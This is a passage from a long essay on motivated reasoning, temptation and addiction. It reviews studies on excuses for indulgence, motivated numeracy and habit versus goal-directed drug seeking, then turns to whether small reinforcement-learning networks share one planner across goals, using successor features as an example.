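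People who want a particular answer may also want to be right. In an experiment by Ellen Berscheid and colleagues, participants watched a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them and liked them better, and the extra attention did not account for the extra liking. Kunda's explanation is that the participants had both goals at once. They wanted to know what their date was like, so they watched carefully, but they also wanted the date to be nice, which biased their conclusions. On this account, both motives shaped their thinking, which is closer to pooling than to complete capture.

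### How much evidence is enough

A wish can also affect when people stop looking for evidence. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, described in Decision Science News, participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering, and could stop once they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards, hoping to find something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. In another of their experiments, people used a strip of paper to test their own saliva for a supposed enzyme deficiency. When an unchanged strip meant bad news, they waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test.

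This kind of bias can occur without false evidence or faulty logic. Someone who wants to believe a conclusion might read reports one at a time, accepting the conclusion once the favourable reports are two ahead but rejecting it only once the unfavourable reports are four ahead. If each report is equally likely to favour or oppose the conclusion, they will accept it two-thirds of the time. If 60 per cent of reports are unfavourable, they will accept it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for someone who requires a lead of three in either direction. The wish makes a large difference in this second case, but the person still rejects the conclusion more often than not.

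### Reasons to have the chocolate

In most theories of self-control, reasoning holds temptation back. De Witt Huberts, Evers and de Ridder (2014), in *Thinking before sinning*, tested whether it can also help people give in. They put a luxury chocolate bar in front of 58 female students who were watching their weight, and asked how tempting it was. The students then ticked the reasons, from a list of 30, for which they would allow themselves such a bar. They ticked 12 on average, and the most common was having something to celebrate. Students who found the bar more tempting tended to tick more reasons, with temptation accounting for about 9 per cent of the variation. In a second study, 36 students wrote down their own reasons, about three each, and temptation accounted for 13 per cent of the variation. Hunger hardly predicted the number of reasons in either study.

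The samples were small, and because the researchers asked for reasons, we can't tell whether the students would have looked for any on their own. The influence might also run the other way, if thinking of many occasions for chocolate makes it more tempting. The researchers also didn't measure whether the students with more reasons ate more.

Other experiments gave people an excuse to indulge and measured how much they ate. In 2012, de Witt Huberts and colleagues had people do a dull task either once for ten minutes or twice for five minutes each. Those who thought they had done it twice ate more snacks afterwards. According to The Psychologist, the researchers concluded that "sometimes people strategically choose to indulge". In a later Dutch experiment, 85 female students wrote about either an academic success or an ordinary day, then tasted M&M's from a large bowl. Those who wrote about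 a success ate 316 kilocalories on average, compared with 198 for the others.

A third experiment used vouchers for a free snack at a campus lunch shop. Women marked their present and ideal weights on a scale that made the distance between the two look either short or long. Among women who wanted to lose weight, those who saw a short distance chose snacks with about 54 more kilocalories than those who saw a long one. The scale made no difference to women who did not want to lose weight, which suggests that an excuse works only when the indulgence conflicts with a person's goal. But the effect only just reached statistical significance, and the comparison group had 53 people.

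In these experiments, people had an excuse before they ate the snack, so the results show that having a reason makes people more likely to indulge, but not that a desire led anyone to find the reason. The chocolate bar studies concern the step from desire to reasons, and the eating experiments concern the step from reasons to indulgence. Judgement is captured only if both steps happen in the same person on the same occasion.

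Excuses might also help a dieter. Prinsen and colleagues (2018) questioned people repeatedly about temptations in their daily lives. When people had a good opportunity to excuse themselves, the conflict they felt was less closely related to the strength of the temptation. But after giving in to a large extent, those with such an opportunity coped better with the next conflict. Perhaps having an excuse for one lapse keeps a person from seeing the lapse as proof that the diet has failed. This is consistent with Ainslie's theory, in which an exception lets a person break a personal rule and still expect to keep it later.

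### A changed judgement or an ignored one

Richard Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that temptation usually changes a person's judgement of what is best. For example, a woman who resolved in the morning to do without chocolate thinks at nine in the evening that going out for some is now the best thing to do. The next morning she no longer thinks so. Holton calls this change "judgement shift". Loewenstein, by contrast, stresses the cases in which people give in while still believing that they shouldn't.

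If Holton is right about the usual case, reconsidering in the evening is a bad idea, because the craving will already have changed the woman's judgement. He therefore thinks that strength of will consists largely in keeping to a resolution without reopening the question. In Loewenstein's cases, reopening the question would do less harm, because the person would reach the same answer as before, but they might still act against it.

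A desire can direct someone's planning without changing their judgement. The addict who rushed out to find heroin knew it was disastrous, but he was apparently still planning how to satisfy his craving. An excuse probably matters more when a desire is weak enough to refuse, such as the desire for a chocolate bar on a table in a psychology department.

The experiments on snacks and drugs rarely show whether people changed their judgement or acted against it. Many of the Amsterdam office workers who had asked for fruit took something unhealthy a week later, but nobody asked them what they now thought best. If asked to advise a colleague who had also requested fruit, they would be expected to recommend the unhealthy snack if their judgement had shifted, and the fruit if they were acting against their judgement.

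### Do better reasoners deceive themselves better?

If a wish can direct reasoning, people who reason well might be especially good at reaching the conclusions they want. Greater intelligence would then serve whichever motive was active, which would count against the idea that far-sighted motives win through intelligence. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, in which Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of figures and asked what it showed.

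*Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024) gives an example of such a table:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better. A quick reading suggests the opposite, because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of cities with gun control where crime rose. Kahan and colleagues chose their figures so that a quick reading would always give the wrong answer. For some participants, the table was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and for others it was about a cream for skin rashes. The experimenters also swapped the column headings to vary which conclusion was correct. They used a separate set of problems to measure numeracy,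 the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

Of all participants, 59 per cent got the answer wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, three-quarters got the skin-cream question right, but only 57 per cent got the gun question right. Political views made no difference to the skin-cream answers. In Kahan and colleagues' statistical model, people who had solved three numeracy problems were 25 percentage points more likely to get the table right if the correct answer was politically welcome than if it was unwelcome. Among people who had solved seven, the difference was 45 points. The increase of 20 points had a margin of error of 16, so it could have been quite small.

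Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in effort. When a quick reading of the table gives a welcome answer, a numerate person stops there and gets it wrong, just as a less numerate person does. When the quick reading is unwelcome, the numerate person checks the proportions and finds the correct answer, which a less numerate person may be unable to do. Ditto and Lopez's participants decided when to stop in a similar way.

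Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) point out in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* that, on this explanation, people are motivated to reason but don't engage in motivated reasoning in Kahan's sense, which is giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits one's group. The people who check the proportions reason correctly and give the figures the weight they deserve. But the motive still influences the shared capacity, because it determines when people use it, even if it doesn't affect how they use it.

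### The replications

The finding of a larger gap among numerate people has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment, with methods registered in advance, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, describe the replication as finding no evidence that numerate people were more biased, although other researchers have classed its results as mixed. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans with questions about immigration. Participants interpreted the figures in line with their views, but the more numerate were not more divided.

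When early studies failed to find the effect, Kahan and Peters replied that it might appear only in samples that properly represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested this in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, with 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population and that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They used the original figures but divided the participants among five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

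People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, a politically convenient answer even helped the less numerate half more (19 points) than the more numerate half (2 points), though this difference was not statistically significant. Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier replication attempts by independent teams. One, in Australia, reproduced the original finding, six did not, and three had mixed results.

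Later work doesn't support the claim either. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two fictitious studies, but the evidence on whether numeracy changed their bias towards their own attitudes was inconclusive. In *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) found that people's bias dropped significantly when they saw a simpler version of the problem. This fits Kunda's view that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can make it look reasonable, since a plain table makes an unsupported conclusion harder to justify.

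The best reasoners are therefore unlikely to be the most prone to motivated reasoning. But ability does not seem to remove the bias either, because across the five topics Stagnaro and colleagues studied, the bias was about as large among numerate people as among others.

### A wish or an earlier belief

An answer that looks motivated may come from what a person already believed. Someone might be 80 per cent sure that gun control reduces crime. She glances at the table and thinks it shows the opposite, but she knows that her first readings of such tables are right only 60 per cent of the time. If she expects studies to find what is true, the odds of 4 to 1 from her earlier belief outweigh the odds of 1.5 to 1 from her reading. She should then be about 73 per cent confident that the table favours gun control, and could give that answer even if she wished the table showed the opposite.

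Critics raised this possibility as an objection to motivated reasoning long before the research on numeracy, and it applies to Ditto and Lopez's medical test too. Most people have good grounds to think they are healthy, so they have reason to repeat a test when the result suggests otherwise.

Researchers can try to separate wishes from earlier beliefs by measuring both. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for participants' earlier beliefs about the topic, the effect of political identity fell from 9 points to 8. Earlier beliefs had a separate effect of 6 points. However, a few survey questions don't capture everything someone believes about gun control, and those beliefs could themselves result from past motivated reasoning. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note that experiments that only swap the column headings cannot separate wishes from earlier beliefs.

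A stricter method compares people with an ideal reasoner. In *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), participants stated how likely they thought a political claim was to be true, received a hint of known reliability, and then stated their belief again. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of a claim should become 67 per cent sure after a hint against it that is right two times in three. This calculation already accounts for their prior belief, so stopping at 75 would mean giving the hint too little weight. More analytic participants tended to come closer to the ideal, which is further evidence against the idea that reasoning ability makes bias worse.

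Experimenters can also randomly assign who has a wish, as in the research on dating. Expecting to go out with someone gives a participant a reason to hope that the person is nice but hardly any evidence that they are. If paying people for correct answers shrinks the bias, that doesn't settle whether a wish caused it. The money may have outweighed a wish, or it may only have made people read the table more carefully and rely less on what they believed before.

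Differences in existing beliefs are less of a problem as a rival explanation when the motive is a craving. A Democrat and a Republican have had decades to acquire different beliefs, but the woman who wants chocolate in the evening knows almost exactly what she knew that morning. An experimenter could ask the same people, once when hungry and once when full, how hard they had worked that day or how much damage one chocolate bar would do to a diet. A difference between their answers could not come from long-held beliefs. It could still come from memories that hunger brings to mind independently of any wish, so the experimenter would also need to ask questions about food whose answers gave no excuse for eating.

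### Excuses and plans

Even a clear result from such an experiment would not settle whether the craving can draw on the ability to plan. Kunda largely set aside research on how motives regulate behaviour and focused on how people form judgements. Participants in the numeracy experiments only had to choose between two statements, and the students with the chocolate bar only had to give reasons. Neither group had to plan a sequence of actions in which each step depended on the one before.

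An excuse also needs less accuracy than a plan, because it only has to satisfy the person who makes it. If the woman persuades herself that she has had an unusually hard day, the excuse serves her craving whether or not it is true. But if she persuades herself that the shop is still open at nine in the evening because she wants it to be, and it is closed, her trip won't satisfy the craving. A craving that biased all her beliefs in its own favour would therefore make her worse at planning. To serve it well, she would have to reason towards the conclusion she wants when deciding whether to go, but reason accurately about how to get there.

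Kunda's distinction between directional and accuracy goals allows for this combination, but none of these experiments looked for it. An experiment could ask people with a craving two kinds of question, such as whether they deserve a treat and how likely a particular shop is to still be open. If a craving directs both judgement and planning, it should change their answers to the first kind but leave their answers to the second as accurate as before.

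## Planning in the search for drugs

Dependence on an expensive, illegal drug is the hardest case for the view that people cannot plan to satisfy short-sighted motives, because it combines a strong motive of this kind with a daily need for accurate planning. Someone dependent on heroin who is wrong about where to find money or a dealer may be ill by the next morning, while someone who craves chocolate and is wrong about a shop's opening hours only goes without chocolate for an evening.

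### A working day

In 1969, Edward Preble and John Casey published *Taking Care of Business*, a study of heroin users in poor parts of New York. They interviewed patients at a state hospital and spent time with users in four neighbourhoods. Heroin there was expensive and of poor quality, so users had to spend much of every day raising money and finding a supply, which took alertness and resourcefulness. Preble and Casey thought heroin gave these people a purpose, and something like a career, more than an escape.

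In a later study, described in a book edited by Hanson, Beschner and colleagues (1985), former heroin addicts interviewed 124 Black men who regularly used heroin in Chicago, New York, Washington and Philadelphia. In the chapter *"Taking Care of Business" Updated*, Walters reports that the men spent most of their time getting the money and connections they needed. They hustled, begged, borrowed, stole, sold drugs and took whatever legal jobs came up. Walters adds that in some respects they led quite ordinary lives.

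These observations show that people can plan day after day to get a drug. That is enough to reject the idea that addiction works only through bypass, and it is hard to reconcile with Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, in which nobody plans. But it doesn't show that a craving was the active motive while they planned. Someone who has just had a dose may spend the afternoon arranging tomorrow's supply because they expect to be in withdrawal by then. They are calm when they make this plan, and their motive concerns a need about a day away, which is further ahead than a craving extends. *The Street Addict Role* suggests another motive. It describes being a street addict as a role that many users are heavily committed to and organise their behaviour and identity around. A user who talks a dealer into giving credit may be protecting a reputation as well as getting heroin.

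Ethnography also reveals little about how well people plan. A researcher on the street meets mostly users who are coping, and few whose plans went badly enough to put them in prison. Morgan and Bennett, in *Variations in the Accomplishment of Persistent Heroin Use in Wales*, point out that much of the earlier interview research follows either the decline of a user's career or the struggles of one small group. Interviews also can't measure whether the same person plans better for heroin than for the rent, which we would need to know to tell capture from weakening.

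### Goal, habit or compulsion

Laboratory experiments can at least test whether drug seeking depends on what the drug is worth to the person at the time. In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, Hogarth (2020) used them to compare three explanations of why people keep taking a drug that harms them. The first is goal-directed choice, in which people take the drug because they expect a lot from it, and expect even more when they are distressed or in withdrawal. The second is habit, which can still change once the person takes the drug and finds it disappointing. The third is compulsion, which continues even after that experience. Habit and compulsion are forms of bypass, while goal-directed choice is compatible with capture or pooling.

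Hogarth favours the first explanation. People with more severe dependence say they would pay more for their drug, and in experiments they choose it more often over food and other rewards. Withdrawal and stress also raise the price people are willing to pay.

High demand doesn't rule out habit, so the devaluation tests are stronger evidence. In several, young smokers learned that one response earned points for tobacco and another earned points for chocolate. The experimenters then let them smoke until they had had enough, showed them health warnings or gave them nicotine through the nose. When the smokers chose again, without seeing what each choice earned, they immediately chose tobacco less often. This drop was as large in the more dependent smokers as in the others.

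Hogarth counts 11 devaluation tests with human drug users, eight of which found no sign that drug use or dependence made people more habitual. In the other three, the people who seemed habitual also knew less about how the task worked. Someone who hasn't learned which key earns which reward can't know which key to press less often when a reward loses value. Hogarth suspects these participants were not very engaged in the task.

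The count is less one-sided than it looks because only three of the eight tests devalued a drug, all of them in young smokers. The other five used food, soft drinks or the threat of something unpleasant such as a shock, so they could not have detected a habit specific to the drug.

The experiments on mood bear most directly on capture. In one, smokers learned to earn tobacco and food points, then smoked until they had had enough. Researchers then put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad mood. The smokers in the good-mood group chose tobacco less often than before, as would be expected of people who had just smoked. In the bad-mood group, those who said their mood had worsened chose tobacco more often than before. In another experiment, drinkers read a gloomy or a cheerful statement before each choice. The gloomy statements led people who said they drank to cope to choose alcohol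 more often.

In both experiments, a temporary state changed the goal of a deliberate choice, as we would expect if the active motive directs planning. However, each choice took only one key press, so the results don't show whether a distressed smoker could find an open shop as efficiently as a calm one.

Hogarth has two main objections to the evidence for habit in rats. Habits appear mostly when a rat has only one lever to press. When it can choose between two levers with different rewards, its behaviour usually stays goal-directed. A rat's habit also fades as soon as pressing the lever delivers the devalued drug again. Most human drug users have many options and receive the drug when they seek it, so Hogarth doubts that such habits explain much of their behaviour.

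Researchers usually measure compulsion by giving rats a shock when they take a drug. A rat might accept shocks because consequences no longer affect it, or because it wants the drug very much. Of 15 studies that also measured how much the rats valued the drug, 11 found that rats that tolerated more punishment valued it more. In an experiment with 127 student drinkers, those with more symptoms of alcohol problems chose alcohol over food more often, but delays and larger food rewards influenced their choices about as much as other students'. However, imagining responsibilities the next day reduced demand for alcohol less among students with a family history of alcoholism, possibly because they gave the next day less weight.

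### The case for habit

Some of the best human evidence for the habit account comes from a 2016 experiment by Karen Ersche and colleagues, which Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* reprints with annotations. They tested 125 people, 72 of whom were dependent on cocaine and still using it. Participants learned by trial and error which responses to pictures of animals earned points towards a cash reward. The experimenters then told them that some outcomes had become worthless, and asked them to respond only to pictures that led to outcomes that still had value. The cocaine users responded to those pictures as often as the other participants did, but responded much more often than them to pictures that led to worthless outcomes.

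In a second task, participants pressed a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist or the other. After the experimenters disconnected one wrist, the cocaine users were no more likely than others to keep pressing the pedal for it, even after long training, so the habit was limited to rewards. But they were worse at avoiding the shocks that still came. Cocaine addiction explained about 13 per cent of the variation in habitual responding, and stressful life events and poor learning during training had even more weight.

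Hogarth lists the picture task as one of three in which drug users knew less about what led to what. Someone unsure which pictures are worthless may respond to all of them, which would produce the same pattern as a habit. Ersche and colleagues checked that poor self-restraint could not explain the whole difference, but that check does not rule out poor knowledge. Also, the reward was money, so the experiment tests whether cocaine users form habits easily and is only indirectly about how they get cocaine.

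Experiments with the two-step task, which measures a short form of planning, are no more decisive. Hogarth lists nine comparisons. Four found less planning or more reliance on past rewards in people dependent on methamphetamine, one group of alcohol-dependent patients, people in an online sample with more severe alcohol problems, and one of two experiments with students. The difference in the alcohol-dependent group disappeared once the researchers allowed for cognitive speed. The other five found no such difference in two further comparisons of alcohol-dependent people with controls, the children of alcoholic fathers, 18-year-old social drinkers, and the second student experiment. None of the studies checked whether participants understood the game, and people who misunderstand it can appear to act from habit even when they are planning. Even a clear deficit would only show that people with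 addictions plan poorly for small prizes in a game.

Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020), in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, defend a version of the habit account that these counts do not refute. They stress that only a small proportion of people who use drugs become addicted, and only after long use, so experiments on young smokers may miss them. In their view, drug seeking becomes compulsive only when habit comes to dominate it and the prefrontal cortex, which normally helps a person override a habit that leads to trouble, becomes less able to do so.

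Their main evidence comes from rats that press one lever to gain access to another, which then provides the drug. After some weeks, rats seeking alcohol no longer pressed less when the alcohol had lost its value, and their seeking had come to depend on the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain associated with habit. When experimenters switched off this region in rats that sought cocaine, the rats' seeking depended on the drug's value again. Other experimenters punished the seeking itself with occasional shocks, and about a fifth of the rats kept seeking the drug. In rats that persisted in seeking cocaine, part of the prefrontal cortex was unusually inactive, and stimulating it made them seek less. Lüscher and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation might also have changed how painful the shocks were. They leave open the possibility that compulsive seeking is instead a deliberate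 choice of a drug that the animal greatly overvalues.

### A new puzzle every day

If addiction required habit, an animal that never had the chance to form a drug-seeking habit should not become addicted. *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?* (Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues, 2017) tested this by making 34 rats solve a different puzzle each day to get cocaine.

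Each cage contained a wheel, a lever and a hole for the rat's nose. In one puzzle, the rat had to press the lever exactly four times and then turn the wheel twice, and a tone sounded after each part. If it pressed a fifth time or poked its nose into the hole, it had to start again. Solving the puzzle gave it five minutes with another lever that delivered cocaine. After a 25-minute break, it could try the same puzzle again, up to ten times a day. The rats worked through 20 puzzles in four weeks. The first three required a single response, and the last ones required five or six.

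The rats improved during each day, but even at the end of a session only about 45 per cent of their responses were correct, and they did no better at the start of later puzzles than at the start of earlier ones. As the weeks went by, they responded faster and took more cocaine, and they became willing to work harder for it.

Singer and colleagues then looked for three signs of addiction: how hard a rat would work for cocaine, how much shock it would accept to get it, and how long it kept trying when none was available. Five of the 15 rats that completed every test were in the top third on at least two of the three. Before the puzzles, these five had not differed from the others on the first two measures. Afterwards they scored higher on both, and they responded more strongly to a light that had accompanied the cocaine. Blocking dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core, a region associated with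 goal-directed seeking, made rats seek cocaine less. Blocking it in the dorsolateral striatum did not, and a low dose of the blocker there made them seek more.

So rats can develop something like addiction without a fixed routine for getting the drug. Lüscher and colleagues object that the rats received shocks when they took cocaine but never while they were solving a puzzle, so the experiment did not test whether flexible seeking persists under punishment. They also interpret the effect of the low dose as a sign that the habit system was involved. Singer and colleagues also did not devalue cocaine. They ran the devaluation test on 12 other rats, which had solved puzzles for sweet pellets and tried less when they were full. A later experiment, *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, did devalue cocaine, and its result favours the habit account, as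 its title indicates.

Even if habit is unnecessary, the rats may not have been using planning to get cocaine. A rat could solve a puzzle by trying things until a tone sounded and then repeating whatever had worked. When the experimenters left out the tones, the rats largely stopped trying. And if a rat had failed for 10 or 15 minutes, its next response gave it access to the cocaine lever anyway, so persistence worked even when the rat had learned nothing. The clearest change over the four weeks was in how fast the rats responded, as we would expect if the motive made them more persistent without improving their planning.

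As with hunger, varying the reward is the way to tell capture from weakening. An experiment could have the same rats solve equally hard puzzles for cocaine and for food, both during withdrawal and at other times.

### Seeking and taking

Singer and colleagues think that taking a drug can become automatic, but getting hold of it usually can't. The psychologist Stephen Tiffany made a similar argument in 1990. A smoker may light a cigarette without thinking, but someone who has to find a new way of getting heroin every day cannot turn the whole process into a routine. Lüscher and colleagues instead think that seeking a drug is more likely to become a habit than taking it. Taking a drug has a prompt and reliable effect, so it can remain goal-directed. The reward for seeking comes later and less reliably, and habits form more easily under those conditions.

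The two sides seem to be describing different activities. In *Incentive Cocaine‐Seeking Habits and Their Compulsive Manifestation*, seeking means pressing a lever for 15 minutes, with every tenth press turning on a cue that the rat associates with cocaine. *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* used a similar procedure and classed 18 per cent of the rats as highly compulsive because they kept pressing despite shocks, even before they had received any cocaine that day. A person who walks to the same corner shop for wine every evening is doing something similar. Preble and Casey's heroin users were doing something different, because a source of money that worked one day might be gone the next.

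How much planning an addiction involves probably depends a great deal on the drug's price, legality and availability. Studies of heroin users may lead us to overestimate how much planning goes into smoking or drinking.

Habit and planning can also work together. Lüscher and colleagues mention "cognitive habits", which need not produce the same movements each time. Suppose that at six o'clock a man automatically thinks of getting a drink, whether or not he would enjoy one. The corner shop is closed, so he works out which friend is likely to have a bottle and invents a reason to visit. A devaluation test would show that his goal came from habit, but his way of reaching it is flexible. This would still be capture, perhaps a more persistent kind, because losing his taste for alcohol would not be enough to stop him planning to get it.

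### Planning to stop

People also plan to avoid using drugs. Someone who has given up drinking may take a different way home, keep no alcohol in the house and arrange to be busy on Friday evenings. In *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability*, Hogarth and Field (2020) reviewed human experiments and found that cues can affect how often people choose a drug, but that the effect is not reliably larger in people with severe dependence. Avoiding cues may therefore help many people who want to stop, whether or not they are severely dependent. But they may not take enough precautions, because people who are not craving a drug tend to underestimate their later cravings, as patients who had just received buprenorphine did.

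People can also use foresight to limit their drug use without ending it. Warburton, Turnbull and Hough, in *Occasional and controlled heroin use*, describe people, some of them dependent, who kept their heroin use stable and regarded it as fairly free of problems. When someone fits heroin around a job and a family, their planning appears to weigh several motives at once rather than serve only the active one. However, people who describe their own use as controlled may be leaving out the occasions when it wasn't.

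In contingency management, a treatment for addiction, patients receive vouchers or other rewards when a test shows that they have not used a drug. The rewards tend to work better when they are larger and come sooner. Ainslie's formula for hyperbolic discounting suggests why speed matters. In an invented example, a person has an impatience of 1 per day, using a drug tonight is worth 40 to them, and abstaining brings a health benefit worth 100 in ten days. Tonight, that benefit is worth only 9. A voucher worth 35 that arrives tomorrow raises the value of abstaining to 27, which is still less than 40. If the voucher arrives tonight, the total is 44, and the person abstains.

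The clinic does much of the planning in such a scheme. The patient has to agree to it at a calm moment and then want the voucher when the time comes. The voucher gives the patient a short-term reason to abstain, so the scheme doesn't depend on the patient planning better for long-term goals than for short-term ones. This fits Hogarth and Field's suggestion that people may recover because other rewards become more valuable to them relative to the drug.

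### What relapse can reveal

Relapse is most common soon after people stop using a drug and becomes less common later. We might expect this pattern if far-sighted motives gained much more from planning than cravings did, because people would get steadily better at staying off the drug. But it could also occur if nobody's planning improved. Imagine 100 people who have just stopped, half of whom have a 50 per cent chance of relapsing each month and half a 5 per cent chance. In the first month, 27.5 per cent of them relapse. By the sixth month, most of those at high risk have already relapsed, so the relapse rate among the people still abstaining is only about 7 per cent.

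Whether craving or foresight appears stronger also depends on how long a study lasts. A person who has a 99 per cent chance of abstaining on any given day has less than a 3 per cent chance of getting through a whole year without a lapse. Over a lifetime, however, only one attempt to quit has to last. If one attempt in five does, a person who makes ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of eventually stopping. The same person could therefore appear as evidence for the power of craving in a one-year study and for the power of foresight in a twenty-year study.

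The predictors of relapse are a little more informative. According to Hogarth, people with alcohol or cocaine dependence whose craving rises more under stress are more likely to relapse, and the price people will pay for a drug predicts how well treatment works. Both measure how much people want the drug rather than how well they plan, which suggests that a good part of the difference between people who relapse and people who don't has little to do with planning, whether to get the drug or to avoid it.

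A better study would record how long people took to get from the first thought of using a drug to taking it, how many steps were involved and what they did when something went wrong. If most relapses happened when the drug was already within reach, planning would contribute little to relapse, and keeping away from the drug would be a good defence. If many followed an hour of borrowing money and phoning around, people would be planning effectively to satisfy their cravings. The amount of planning probably varies with the drug and the place, since people need to plan much less where a dealer delivers within half an hour.

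## Small neural networks with one planner and several goals

A complete record of how someone got a drug would not show whether the same part of the brain plans for the drug and for the rent. Artificial neural networks are easier to examine, because a researcher can read every value inside one, change a single value and run the same situation again. Networks small enough to study in this way solve mazes and puzzles, and their goals are much simpler than human motives. They can still show whether training tends to produce a planner that several goals use, which is what the objection assumes people have.

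In such a network, the goal signal is whatever represents the current goal, such as an input or a set of internal values. A redirection test changes only this signal. If the goals share a planner, the network should pursue the new goal as skilfully as the old one. However, a network with two separate planners and a switch between them would also pass.

A damage test can tell the two arrangements apart. The experimenter disables the part that seems to do the planning. If the goals share it, foresight should get worse for all of them, while actions that need no foresight should survive. (Without that last condition, blinding the network would count as damage to its planner.)

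An input test checks whether the present input alone determines which goal is active, an arrangement called context gating. The experimenter gives the network the same input after different histories. If the network pursues different goals, its memory must also affect which goal is active. A network can have a shared planner in either case. But if the input alone determines the goal, a far-sighted goal can stay active only if the agent, while pursuing it, steers away from inputs that activate rival goals, which is the strategy the dominance argument describes.

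### Foresight as a shared prediction

Some designers make goals share foresight on purpose. In Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns what its actions will lead to separately from how much it wants those things. A list of features, φ, describes what happens at each step, for example how much sweetness and how much water the agent gets. A list of weights, w, describes how much each feature currently counts. The successor features of an action, ψ, are the features the agent expects from then on, discounted by how far away they are:

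ψ = φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

Here φ₀ is what comes immediately, φ₁ is what comes a step later, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. To value the action, the agent multiplies each entry in ψ by its weight and adds up the results. Barreto and colleagues suggest that we can model an animal's change from hungry to thirsty as a new set of weights applied to the same predictions.

Suppose an agent at a junction can turn left for an immediate sweet worth 3 and a drink of water worth 4, or turn right for a sweet worth 10 that is five steps away. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the distant sweet is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9. If sweetness has a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0, the agent turns right, since 5.9 is more than 3. If the weights are reversed, it turns left for the water. If both weights are one half, it also turns left, since left is worth 3.5 and right 2.95. This is the weighted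 sum that Ruthenis proposed for shards, so the agent can use the same predictions for either capture or pooling.

A craving that changes only the weights leaves the agent as patient as before. Doubling the weight on sweetness doubles the value of both sweets, so an agent that cares only about sweetness still passes up the small sweet for the large one, however strong the craving. The craving then has a long horizon, like the appetite of Plato's miser. A drive that lowers the discount factor to 0.5 is short-sighted, because the large, distant sweet is then worth only 0.3 and the agent takes the small, immediate one. The agent prefers the large sweet only when the discount factor is above about 0.79.

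But the agent cannot reuse its successor features with a new discount. An entry of 5.9 could come from a sweet worth 10 that is five steps away or one worth 5.9 now, and the agent cannot tell which from the number. Barreto and colleagues keep the discount the same for every task. In their design, a short-sighted drive would need its own set of predictions, which is a reason to doubt that motives with different horizons could share everything. A planner that works through the steps one by one can instead apply any discount at the end.

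Human motives may change both the weights and the discount. The craving that Konova and colleagues induced worked like a change of weights, while hunger seems to change the discount, since it can make people less patient even for rewards other than food.

Successor features are also limited because they depend on a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) includes this dependence in the definition. The prediction for turning right assumes that the agent then behaves as it usually does. Suppose it learned its usual behaviour while thirsty, and would turn straight back towards the water. Its prediction for turning right would then leave out the large sweet and include only the small one, reached two steps later than if it had turned left. The agent would value turning right at 0.9² ×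 3 ≈ 2.4 and turning left at 3, so with a new craving for sweetness it would turn left and never find the large sweet, worth 10.

To reduce this problem, Barreto and colleagues let the agent store successor features for several old policies. At each step, it values them all with the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They prove that, apart from errors in the predictions, this is at least as good as following the best of the old policies. They also show that the loss compared with ideal behaviour is at most

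2/(1 − γ) × (largest feature size × distance between the new weights and the nearest practised ones + prediction error).

The factor in front is 20 with a discount of 0.9 and 4 with a discount of 0.5. The guarantee is therefore little use to an agent with a long horizon unless the agent has practised a similar goal. This agent needs experience of a route, unlike the thirsty rats, which needed experience of what sugar water was worth to them.

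In one of Barreto and colleagues' experiments, an agent crossed four simulated rooms and could pick up three kinds of object. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 moves and gave the objects new values. Agents with successor features collected on average more than twice as much reward as agents that reused old policies in a simpler way, which in turn collected about twice as much as agents using a standard learning method. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm practised reaching for four of twelve targets. Practice with one target also improved its reaching for the others, including the eight it never trained on.

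These agents pass the redirection test for goals similar to ones they have practised. Erasing all the stored predictions should also make them fail at every goal, but that follows from the design, so it wouldn't be evidence about what training produces. The result of the input test depends on the experiment. The robot arm received a description of its target as an input, while the agent in the four rooms had to learn the new weights from its rewards, so it could have different goals in the same room. Barreto and colleagues note that an agent could instead compute the weights from what it observes, and so set its goal before receiving any reward.

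### Shared parts that a context selects

When a network isn't designed to share anything, researchers have to find out afterwards what training produced. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks of a few hundred units on 15 short tasks. In one task, the network receives a direction, remembers it during a delay and then responds in that direction, while in another it responds in the opposite direction. Throughout each trial, one of 15 rule inputs indicates the current task.

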